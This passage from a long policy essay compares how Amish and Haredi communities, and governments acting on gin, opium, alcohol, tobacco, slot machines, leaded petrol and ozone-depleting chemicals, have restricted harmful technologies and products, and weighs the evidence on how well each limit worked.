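Some critics see these arrangements as a way for leaders to control members. Amish bishops decide which questions reach a vote, and in 1910 leaders argued, among other objections, that the telephone tempted women to gossip. Companies were then advertising it as a cure for the loneliness of farm life, and women who spent their days at home may have lost the most from the ban. Ems, who admires much of what she saw, also reports strictly enforced gender roles, little formal schooling for children and shunning that can be devastating.

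The usual reply is that the Amish choose their rules as adults. They request baptism, usually between 17 and 21, and the church does not hold them to its rules, the Ordnung, before then. In some communities, teenagers own phones that their parents are not allowed to have. At least 85% of Amish children eventually join the church. Women also vote, and Nolt cites anecdotal evidence that their opinions have sometimes been decisive.

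Few citizens ever make such an explicit promise to obey their country's laws. But a nineteen-year-old who considers refusing has not been to high school, and nearly all her relatives and friends may be inside the church. The 85% who join could be content or could find refusing too hard, and the figure doesn't show how many join for each reason. They are also accepting a whole way of life, so the figure doesn't show how many would choose the telephone rule by itself.

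The reply is much weaker for the kosher phone, because Haredi Jews make no comparable choice to join as adults and rabbis run the committee without a vote among phone users. The committee can also block individual numbers. The Jerusalem Post describes operators blocking tens of thousands of numbers on kosher phones, including a suicide-prevention hotline, which reportedly affected about half a million people. One operator, Rami Levy Communications, said the authority to block numbers lay with the committee.

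The rabbis also have their own interest in restricting smartphones, which give access to chat groups where Haredim can criticise them. Pressure from parents and school heads helped bring about a compromise in 2026 between the committee and a rival provider of kosher phones, so ordinary members have some influence. Still, the kosher phone is closer to control by a ruler than the Amish telephone rule is.

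### What a nation could copy

Regular review would be the easiest part of the Amish system to copy. Each district goes over its Ordnung twice a year, which reminds people of the reasons for rules even if they never experienced what prompted them. A parliament could do something similar by giving a law an expiry date and debating it again before renewing it.

A country could also wait before adopting a technology. The Amish man who described the review says his people are 10 to 30 years behind the rest of America. This delay lets them avoid Collingridge's dilemma, because they can see what a device has done to their neighbours before they depend on it themselves. Countries can learn from one another in this way, but one of them has to go first, and an app can reach users in dozens of countries before anyone knows its effects.

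States are better placed than rabbis to use a chokepoint such as the mobile operators, because they can regulate operators directly. The rabbis' committee needed the operators' agreement and later the help of a law.

Agreement on a standard is harder to reproduce. The Amish share a view of what a good life is, and some of those who reject it leave. A large country cannot expect a fifth of its citizens to leave whenever it decides how to limit a technology. The Amish can sustain such losses because their families average five or more children. If 85% of five children join the church, a couple still adds more than four members. The Amish population grew by 32% between 2017 and 2026, although this does not prove that limits on technology caused the growth. A large country would probably have to settle for narrower standards that people with different beliefs can accept, such as protecting children's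 sleep.

Amish neighbours worship in one another's homes, so they notice new devices without needing inspectors. To learn as much about millions of households, a government would need surveillance that many citizens would reject. A school is more like a church district, because staff and parents can agree on a rule and see whether pupils follow it.

Both communities also depend on people who do not follow their rules. The Amish hire drivers who own cars and sell furniture to customers who order online. Clalit, Israel's largest health fund, is developing a voice system so that kosher phone users can book appointments without an app, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO SMARTPHONE NEEDED*. A nation that restricts a technology can sometimes rely on other countries similarly, for instance by importing what it no longer makes. If every country gave up the technology, no country could supply it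 to the others.

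## How far laws have limited gin, opium, alcohol, cigarettes and slot machines

Unlike an Amish district, whose members promised at baptism to obey it, a parliament governs millions of people who made no such promise. Laws on gin, opium, alcohol, cigarettes and slot machines are the closest precedents for restricting something on that scale after it has caused harm. Intoxicants and gambling are ancient, but technology changed how people consumed them. Cheap distilling made strong spirits affordable for London's poor around 1700, and the cigarette-rolling machine made cigarettes affordable in the 1880s. Drugs act on the brain more directly than a phone does, so phones may be easier to give up than these cases suggest.

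### Gin in London

The English government helped to create the gin trade that it later tried to suppress. After William of Orange took the throne in 1688, the government restricted imports of French brandy, and in 1690 it ended the monopoly of London's guild of distillers. According to History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*, about 1,500 stills were set up in the city, and by 1735 they were producing over six million gallons of raw spirits a year. In the poorer districts, one house in every four or five sold gin by the dram, and other sellers used stalls, wheelbarrows and cellars.

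Londoners noticed the harm from gin early because they could see drunkenness in the street, but they also blamed gin for crime and poverty that had other causes. Nicholls, in *A new kind of drunkenness*, finds that anxieties about class, the economy and national identity ran through the whole debate. The campaigners included a bishop, a physician and the MP Sir Joseph Jekyll. Few gin drinkers had a vote, so Parliament's limits were closer to a ruler's control than to a decision by the drinkers.

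*Can legislation prevent debauchery* (Warner, Her and colleagues, 2001) describes the gin acts as the first systematic attempt by a government to control alcohol sales. The act of 1729 taxed flavoured spirits, so distillers sold them unflavoured. Jekyll and his allies then asked for a law that would be "in its nature a prohibition". The act of 1736, which Parliament passed within a few weeks, required retailers to buy a £50 annual licence and pay 20 shillings on every gallon.

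Hardly anyone bought a licence. Officials had to catch thousands of small sellers one at a time and relied on informers, whom Parliament rewarded with money. Crowds attacked the informers. Protest in the capital became so strong that the authorities gave up enforcing the act. Output fell at first, then climbed to about eight million gallons in 1743. That year Parliament, which needed money for a war, replaced the act with lower taxes and cheaper licences.

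The 1751 act was less ambitious. It raised the duty on spirits moderately, and a licence cost a small fraction of the £50 that Parliament had demanded in 1736. The act confined licences to established premises and banned distillers from supplying unlicensed sellers. Officials could now watch the distillers, who were far fewer than the people selling gin from wheelbarrows and could not hide as easily.

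Loxton, in *What Was the Gin Craze*, reports that gin production fell from 7 million gallons in 1751 to 4.25 million in 1752, its lowest level in two decades. She thinks production fell because grain became more expensive, which raised food prices and reduced wages, whereas *History Today* credits the Gin Act of 1751. A University of Victoria handout lists both causes, along with the Methodist revival and campaigns against gin.

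Output dropped by about 40% within a year of the 1751 act, years before the decade's worst harvests in 1756 and 1757, so the act probably caused this first fall. After those harvests, Parliament banned distilling from grain for about three years to save food, so the later 1750s cannot show whether the act worked. Better evidence comes from 1825, when Parliament reversed the act after 74 years and cut the English duty on spirits by nearly 40% to discourage smuggling. Consumption rose sharply, and gin shops grew into large gin houses. Grain prices cannot explain why people drank more as soon as the tax fell, so the duty had probably been holding consumption down.

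### Opium in China

Opium was hard for China to limit because the country both grew and imported it. Merchants could have made up for a cut in Chinese production by importing more from British India, and Chinese farmers could have made up for a cut in imports by planting more poppies. In 1907, Britain and China agreed to reduce exports and production together. Britain would reduce Indian exports each year for three years, and continue for another seven if China reduced its own production at the same rate.

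China's imperial government ordered the suppression of opium in 1906, when many reformers saw the drug as a cause of national weakness. According to figures compiled for an international commission in Shanghai, the Chinese crop fell from about 35,000 tonnes in 1906 to 22,000 tonnes in 1908. *Reform, Nationalism and Internationalism* (1991), a study of the campaign's first years, describes a marked fall in both cultivation and consumption by the end of 1908, and calls the achievement startling given how weak the dynasty was.

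Britain also recognised China's "pronounced success" in a further agreement, and agreed to continue the reductions until both the opium exports and the Chinese crop reached zero in 1917 (FCDO, 1911). Britain would end the exports sooner if China proved that it no longer grew opium. By the end of 1915, officials had declared all but six provinces free of poppies, according to a document on the website HKinTexts.

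India's opium exports were easy to cut because the colonial government controlled them. Poppies in China grew in countless small fields, so officials there had no single place to cut off the supply. According to *Harms caused by China's 1906-17 opium suppression intervention*, which draws on British Foreign Office records, the authorities in many areas destroyed farmers' property, confiscated their land, and publicly tortured and executed people. Soldiers often put down resistance brutally. Few farmers received compensation or help to grow something else, so the campaign left many of them poorer. The Chinese government cooperated with Britain and enforced the limit, but it took no account of what the farmers wanted.

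China's limit on opium lasted only as long as its central government. The dynasty fell in 1912, and rival generals divided the country after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916. They taxed opium to fund their armies, and some fined farmers who refused to plant it. By the 1930s China again grew more opium than any other country.

China's Communist government banned opium in 1950, soon after taking control of the mainland. The campaign peaked in 1952, when officials held public trials and mass meetings and pressed families to report relatives. The authorities punished traffickers most harshly and generally gave users time to quit. By the government's own count, police made more than 80,000 arrests and courts passed more than 800 death sentences. Land reform had placed officials in villages that no earlier government had controlled so closely.

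Historians generally accept that opium use collapsed, although nobody independent counted users before or after. The ban held until traffickers brought heroin across the southern border in the 1980s. It is the clearest case here of a state quickly ending mass use of a drug. It also depended on powers over daily life that users could not refuse and that voters in a democracy would be unlikely to grant.

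### Alcohol in the United States

American Prohibition needed more political support than any other limit in this group because it required a constitutional amendment, which two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states must approve. Most states already had bans when national Prohibition took effect in January 1920. Its supporters had spent decades linking drink to poverty, domestic violence and saloon politics. The amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it.

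Nobody recorded alcohol sales while Prohibition made them illegal. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* therefore estimates consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that normally rise and fall with drinking. By this estimate, consumption fell at the start to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Consumption hardly changed when Prohibition ended, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

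The first fall was therefore very large, but Prohibition may not have caused all of it. State bans, wartime taxes and limits on brewing had reduced drinking before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) uses state records of deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease common in heavy drinkers, to separate these influences. It estimates that constitutional prohibition lowered cirrhosis by about 10% to 20%, and that the states' own bans had little effect.

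*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found an even weaker result, that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron suggests that drinkers may not have been very sensitive to price, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive. He finds some support for a third explanation, that prices did not rise much because smugglers and illegal brewers avoided taxes and regulations. His estimates disagree partly because cirrhosis takes years to develop and mainly affects heavy drinkers, who may have been the least willing to stop. Americans clearly drank less in the 1920s than they had ten years earlier, but nobody has settled how much of the decline the amendment caused.

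Enforcement was the weakest step. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents for the whole country. Anyone with sugar and yeast could make alcohol at home, and ships and lorries brought it in from Canada and the Caribbean. *From Prohibition to Regulation* reports that people broke the law openly and on a massive scale, and that alcohol was readily available in most of the country. Some of it was poisonous. Many Americans had voted for politicians who supported the ban, but many of them, or their neighbours, still wanted to drink.

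The United States repealed Prohibition in December 1933, after nearly fourteen years. Gang violence and corruption had turned many former supporters against the ban, including a large organisation of women who argued that it endangered their families. Then the Depression reduced income tax receipts, and a legal trade was expected to bring jobs and revenue. Most states licensed private sellers or opened their own shops, and restricted opening hours and buyers' ages, rather than return to the saloons of 1910. Drinking in the first years after repeal was about the same as in the last years of the ban. Regulation had therefore restrained drinking about as much as a prohibition that the states could not enforce, although poverty also kept drinking down.

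### Cigarettes after 1950

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies showing that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and American broadcasters stopped carrying it in 1971. England did not ban smoking in indoor workplaces and pubs until 2007, 57 years after these studies.

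The delay was partly due to the disease itself, since lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, and smokers could see plenty of healthy smokers around them. The tobacco companies made the harm harder to notice. In 1954 American manufacturers published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised research. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain this delay, because the harm was known and the companies worked to keep others from believing it.

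Most smokers also seem to regret their habit. Michelle Mitchell, the head of Cancer Research UK, says in the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) that three quarters of smokers wish they had never started. She was celebrating a law she had campaigned for and did not explain how the question was put, but her figure fits the usual finding. Smokers who regret the habit do not endorse their own use, so a tax or a smoking ban can help some of the people it restricts, as the addiction studies of social media would also suggest.

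Governments often used several measures at once, which makes it difficult to separate their effects. The evidence is best for taxes, because they change at different times in different places. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%, as some people quit and others smoke less. Young people tend to respond more, because they have less money and haven't smoked for as long. Taxes also take a larger share of income from poor people who keep smoking than from richer smokers.

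Smoke-free laws were easier to justify once researchers showed in the 1980s that smoke harms people nearby, such as a waitress who had not chosen to breathe her customers' smoke. The laws also changed smokers' behaviour. In workplaces that became entirely smoke-free, the share of employees who smoked was typically a few percentage points lower, and the remaining smokers smoked fewer cigarettes a day. This may be partly because people trying to quit no longer sat with colleagues who were lighting up.

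Advertising bans seem to do little unless they are comprehensive. If a government bans only television advertising, companies can move their spending to magazines, sport and shop displays. A comprehensive ban reduces consumption by several per cent, according to estimates for rich countries, which is less than a large tax rise can achieve.

About 45% of British adults smoked in 1974. Think Global Health's *Will the UK's Generational Tobacco Ban Survive* puts the share in England at 10.4% now. Laws were only part of the cause, since warnings, help with quitting and, recently, vapes also contributed. But the smoking rate fell by about three quarters while adults could still legally buy cigarettes.

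### Bans by date of birth

The United Kingdom has decided to end legal tobacco sales gradually. From 1 January 2027, shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Buying it for them will also be an offence, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026). Smoking will remain legal, and all adults will still be able to buy vapes.

A law of this kind avoids the most obvious source of resistance, because nobody who can already buy cigarettes legally loses the right to do so. The problem for collective control is that older voters decided for people who could not vote, since everyone the ban will bind was 17 or younger when it passed in April 2026. Its supporters can reply that most smokers start in their teens and later regret it. Bentley (2026), in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, objects that such bans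 undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of earlier prohibitions. His objection will become stronger as the group ages, because in the 2040s a shop will have to refuse a customer of 35 but be able to serve one of 36.

The ban may also be hard to enforce, because people in the UK don't have to carry identification. The budget for local trading standards officers, who check shops, fell by 39% during the 2010s, and some London boroughs have only one or two qualified staff. The government has provided £10 million for about 80 more officers in England. According to Think Global Health, officers can issue £200 fines, and a licensing scheme will let the authorities act against shops that break the rules. Nathan Davies, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, estimates that the ban could bring smoking among people aged 30 or under in England below 5% by 2049. In areas where more people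 smoke, he estimates this could take about ten years longer.

New Zealand's parliament passed a birth-date ban in 2022, together with plans to cut the number of tobacco outlets from 6,000 to 600 and remove 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes. The three measures were due to begin between 2024 and 2027, according to the New Zealand government's *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill*. A new coalition repealed them on 28 February 2024, before any of them took effect, as RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024) reports.

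The minister responsible, Casey Costello, told reporters that the scheme was untested, that existing help for smokers was working, and that the government had to consider retailers and crime, according to 1News' *Smokefree laws govt to repeal legislation under urgency* (2024). According to Think Global Health, the government also wanted the money for tax cuts. The repeal doesn't show whether the ban would have reduced smoking.

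Davies argues that support for tobacco laws grows once people are used to them. If he is right, a law is most vulnerable after it passes but before it takes effect. The British ban will begin more than two years before August 2029, the latest date for the next general election. But ministers still have to write many of the detailed rules, including those for licensing, and campaigners expect this to take until 2029. Nigel Farage, who leads Reform UK, has promised to scrap the act if his party wins. In a survey paid for by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, 68% of English adults supported the ban, as did half of Reform's supporters.

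Elsewhere, the record of bans based on birth date is mixed. In the Maldives, nobody born in 2007 or later, including tourists, may buy or use tobacco, and a shop that sells to them risks a fine of about $3,200 (HealthDay, *Maldives becomes first nation to ban smoking for an entire generation*). The American campaign group ASH (2026) counts 26 towns in Massachusetts with such bans, though smokers there may be able to buy cigarettes in the next town. A New York bill that would ban both tobacco and vapes for anyone born after 2007 had reached a state assembly committee by June (Tobacco Reporter, *New York Introduces Bill for Generational Nicotine Ban*, 2026).

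Tobacco companies have fought bans based on birth date in court as well as in parliaments. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference with Endgame Policies*, Balanga, a city in the Philippines, banned sales in 2016 to anyone born from 2000 onwards, but the ban ended in 2018 after the industry sued. Malaysia withdrew its plan for a similar ban. No country has yet had a birth-date ban long enough to show whether it keeps people from smoking as adults.

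### Slot machines in Norway

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, run by more than a hundred private companies in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. As treatment centres reported more patients with gambling problems, the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines. The private operators challenged the decision through all three levels of the Norwegian courts and in the court of the European Free Trade Association, but lost.

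Norway's government banned slot machines from taking banknotes from July 2006 and made operators remove the machines at the end of June 2007. Norsk Tipping introduced replacements mainly from 2009, with about a fifth as many machines. Players had to identify themselves with a card, which capped their losses and let them set lower limits or exclude themselves.

The machines disappeared nationwide on the same date, so researchers could treat their removal as a natural experiment and compare the country before and after. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of about 28,000 people from 2005 to 2018. The figures below are its estimates of the share of people who took part at least once in the previous year.

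| | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Participation in machine gambling fell by about 17 percentage points after the first period. The three alternatives in the table together gained about 2 points, and some people may be counted in more than one row. Many players seem to have gambled because the machine was beside the supermarket checkout. If most had needed to gamble, many more would have switched to foreign websites or to bingo halls, which still had similar machines.

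Gambling revenue also dropped by a third between 2005 and 2008, and calls to the national helpline fell by nearly 70%, from 2,100 a year to 657. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 adults who had used the machines, and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after the removal. This is stronger evidence than the helpline figures because it compares the same people before and after.

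Teenagers also gambled less after the removal. Psykologtidsskriftet's *Forbud mot spill gir Samfunnsgevinst* (2012) summarises a doctoral thesis by Marianne Bang Hansen, who found that the decline occurred at every level of play, from occasional players upwards. She also found that the number of young people with gambling problems rose and fell with the total amount of gambling. This matters for a limit that applies to everyone, because if only casual players had stopped, the removal would have inconvenienced people who needed no help without helping the heavy players.

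The comparison has several weaknesses. Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark, which had no such reform, although it rose in Finland and Iceland. Few of the Norwegians whom the researchers tried to reach took part in the surveys. In 2010, for example, the response rate was 10%. The Norwegian Gaming Authority, which regulates the market, commissioned the surveys, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with it. These weaknesses cannot plausibly explain the collapse in machine gambling, but they leave some doubt about how much of the wider fall in gambling the reform caused.

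Gambling problems later returned in Norway as phones gave people another way to gamble. The share of people with moderate or serious problems fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.0% in 2013, then rose to 4.5% in 2019, though the exact changes are uncertain because the surveys used somewhat different methods. Online gambling grew quickly over the same years, and by 2019 nearly half of gamblers had used a mobile phone to gamble. At a clinic in Bergen, slot machine players were a majority of the gamblers in treatment before the reform and a third afterwards, according to Science Norway. The government responded to online gambling by restricting payments to foreign operators and advertising for them, which is much harder than removing slot machines from public places.

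### Bans and partial limits compared

Taxes and limits on where and by whom a product may be sold have mostly lasted longer than outright bans. Parliament kept the gin law of 1751 for 74 years but the near-prohibition of 1736 for only seven. Tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws have lasted through many changes of government, and American states still license alcohol more than ninety years after national Prohibition ended. Kevin Kelly's claim that prohibitions only postpone technologies fits the bans of 1736 and 1920 well, although partial limits replaced both.

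The comparison is somewhat unfair to bans, which may face harder cases because governments are more likely to try them when milder measures have failed, as Parliament did with gin in 1736. Two bans also worked. China's ban on opium in the 1950s relied on exceptional force. Norway banned only one kind of gambling machine, and people could still bet on horses or buy lottery tickets. A ban seems easiest to maintain when it removes the most harmful form of a product and leaves a milder one on sale.

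Much of the difference in how well these laws worked comes from the number of places where officials had to enforce them. It was easier to tax London's distillers than to chase its gin sellers, and easier to stop opium ships leaving Calcutta than to search every field in Sichuan for poppies. Slot machines need floor space, electricity and a shopkeeper's permission, which limits where they can operate. Cigarettes come from a few large factories, and although smugglers evade the tax, few smokers can make a good cigarette from tobacco they grow themselves. Prohibition was harder to enforce because people could make alcohol at home. The places where officials need to enforce a rule can also change, as they did when Norwegian gamblers went online.

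Revenue can lead governments to keep a limit or to drop it. A tax pays for its own enforcement and gives the finance ministry a reason to defend it, but the government also loses income if people stop buying. Chinese generals revived opium for its revenue, the American treasury found legal alcohol attractive during the Depression, and New Zealand's coalition had tax cuts to pay for when it repealed planned limits on cigarettes. Governments face less of this pressure with a partial limit than with a ban, because they can reduce use and still collect some tax.

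Cigarette smokers accepted restrictions that drinkers evaded partly because most smokers regret having started, whereas many Americans in the 1920s liked drinking and saw no reason to stop. Nobody surveyed London's gin drinkers or China's opium smokers in the same way, so this explanation rests mainly on cigarettes and Prohibition. Regret alone was not enough. Smokers had wanted to quit for decades before governments made it easier, and a person who wants to stop next month may still buy a packet today. A milder substitute helps such a person quit. British smokers can switch to vapes, but drinkers under Prohibition had no legal alternative that contained much alcohol.

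## How leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals were stopped worldwide

Most drivers did not notice the switch to unleaded petrol, whereas a British smoker notices the switch to vaping. Drivers had no preference for lead as long as their car ran smoothly. People who owned fridges and spray cans did not care whether these contained chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments could therefore stop both products almost everywhere without changing anyone's habits. They still had to notice the harm and act across borders, which took a century for leaded petrol and several decades for the ozone-depleting chemicals.

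### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists working for General Motors in Ohio discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead improved engine performance, as Chemistry World recounts. The additive stopped "knocking", in which some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment and wastes power. Filling stations began to sell leaded petrol in 1923.

Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1924 the lead additive poisoned workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made it. Five died and dozens went to hospital, many with convulsions. New York City banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop slowly, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public recognised the danger.

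The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to compare men who worked with leaded petrol with those who did not. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further research. The government left this research to the industry, and sales resumed in 1926.

For about forty years, companies with a stake in leaded petrol paid for most of the research on its safety. At first they had few independent findings to dispute, unlike tobacco companies later. Robert Kehoe, the manufacturer's medical adviser, led the industry-funded research at the University of Cincinnati. He found lead even in people who had no contact with the industry, including villagers in rural Mexico, and concluded that it was natural in the human body and harmless below a fairly high level. He also argued that critics should have to prove harm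 before anyone restricted the additive, although few of them could afford to look for it.

The geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead in the body for a natural one. Patterson had been trying to work out the age of the Earth by measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks and meteorites, so he had to keep out lead from the air and dust in his laboratory. He then used the same methods on seawater and polar ice. Surface water contained more lead than deep water, which suggested that much of it had arrived recently, and ice from Greenland showed a steep rise in lead in the twentieth century. In 1965 Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The people Kehoe had treated as unexposed were contaminated too.

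Patterson had not shown that these amounts hurt anyone. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, collected milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston because teeth retain lead from earlier years. In 1979 he compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had obvious lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests after he allowed for differences between their families.

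Nobody could notice a four-point loss in one child, because her score may vary by that much between tests. But if IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, taking four points from every child raises the share scoring below 70 from about 2.3% to about 4.2%. A simple comparison would need about 220 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Needleman's groups were smaller, and critics disputed his methods for years, but larger studies later supported his findings.

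Poor children were also more likely to live beside busy roads and in homes with old lead paint, so researchers had to separate the effects of petrol, paint and poverty. Because nearly all petrol contained lead, they could find hardly anyone who had not been exposed to lead.

Consumers had little reason to solve the problem themselves. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that markets supply safety well when the harm to customers is immediate and visible. Airlines, for example, have cut deaths per passenger about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when harm is slow or falls on other people, and both were true of leaded petrol. A father who paid extra for unleaded fuel would have removed almost none of the lead his children breathed.

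The United States began to phase out leaded petrol partly to protect catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975 to reduce smog. Lead ruined the converters, so filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol. Regulators were also starting to limit the lead in other petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. This was strong evidence that petrol had been a major source, and in 1985 the government cut the amount of lead still allowed by about 90%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union did so in 2000.

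Poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme helped launch a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it in 2006, and Algeria, the last country, stopped in July 2021. Innospec, a major manufacturer of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. The UN estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021), though such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how small doses of lead affect health. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

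Rob De Jong, UNEP's head of sustainable mobility, said leaded petrol was a mistake from the start, though people may not have known it then (UNEP). Henderson did foresee the danger, but nobody in 1925 could have measured the harm from small doses.

Countries ended leaded petrol without a treaty because much of the lead from exhaust settles near the road, so a government could protect its own children whatever its neighbours did.

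### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs replaced flammable or toxic refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) would then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

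Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the process thousands of times. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Even so, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and by the early 1980s the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned CFCs in most of these sprays, though other uses of CFCs kept growing.

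In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted such a loss. Scientists later found that icy polar clouds help turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made chemicals as the primary cause of the ozone hole.

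### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

Because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, every country benefited when one gave them up, but only that country paid the cost. A country could therefore benefit from others' cuts while continuing to use CFCs itself. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they had to make joining more attractive than staying out.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to restrict trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them, such as fridges. An example with invented numbers shows how this could persuade countries to join. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3, while losing this trade with the whole market would cost it 10, and losing part of it proportionally less. When countries making up 20% of the market have joined, staying out costs only 2, so the country stays out. When two thirds of the market has joined,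 staying out costs nearly 7, so it joins. The same pressure to follow others that keeps pupils on a platform they dislike here leads more countries to give up CFCs.

The treaty also could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This protected early members, just as a minimum number of signatures protects parents who sign a smartphone pledge. Because every country eventually joined, it is hard to tell how many did so to avoid the trade restrictions.

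Poorer countries had another objection. China and India were beginning to produce fridges for huge populations and did not want to pay for damage caused mainly by richer countries. The treaty gave developing countries about ten more years, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund to cover those countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The original treaty required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. But members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end almost all CFC production by 2000, and two years later richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. David Collingridge advised choosing paths that people can correct quickly, and this arrangement let governments start before they knew how large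 a cut they would need.

Officials also had few companies to deal with. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 it publicly supported an international limit. DuPont and its rivals could expect to sell the replacements, often at a higher price. A social media company would have no such replacement to sell if its users left and spent the time sleeping.

The United States, the largest consumer, also had strong reasons of its own to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans tens of billions of dollars and save them trillions, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency's estimates also showed that a cut would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone. Negotiators therefore had to persuade other countries to join, but they did not need every large country to act against its own interests.

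### What happened to the chemicals and the hole

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Emissions fell more slowly than production because old fridges and foam keep leaking them. Estimated emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, fell from more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 55,000 in the 2000s.

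The air recovers more slowly still, since CFCs can last for decades or longer. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO, the UN's weather agency, helps organise the official assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

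The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. In 2025, ozone loss peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. One NASA-linked scientist estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The hole is expected to recover by the 2070s, according to the same article.

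In 2018 scientists found that someone was breaking the rules on CFC-11. The amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which implied that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

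The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase. The treaty had no police force, but independent measurements made the offence hard to deny, and China had a reputation and a place in the fund to protect. It also helped that the two monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase as precisely.

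The same methods still reveal gaps, such as the mismatch KT Press reports between countries' figures for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and measurements of the air. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the network that monitors ozone is shrinking.

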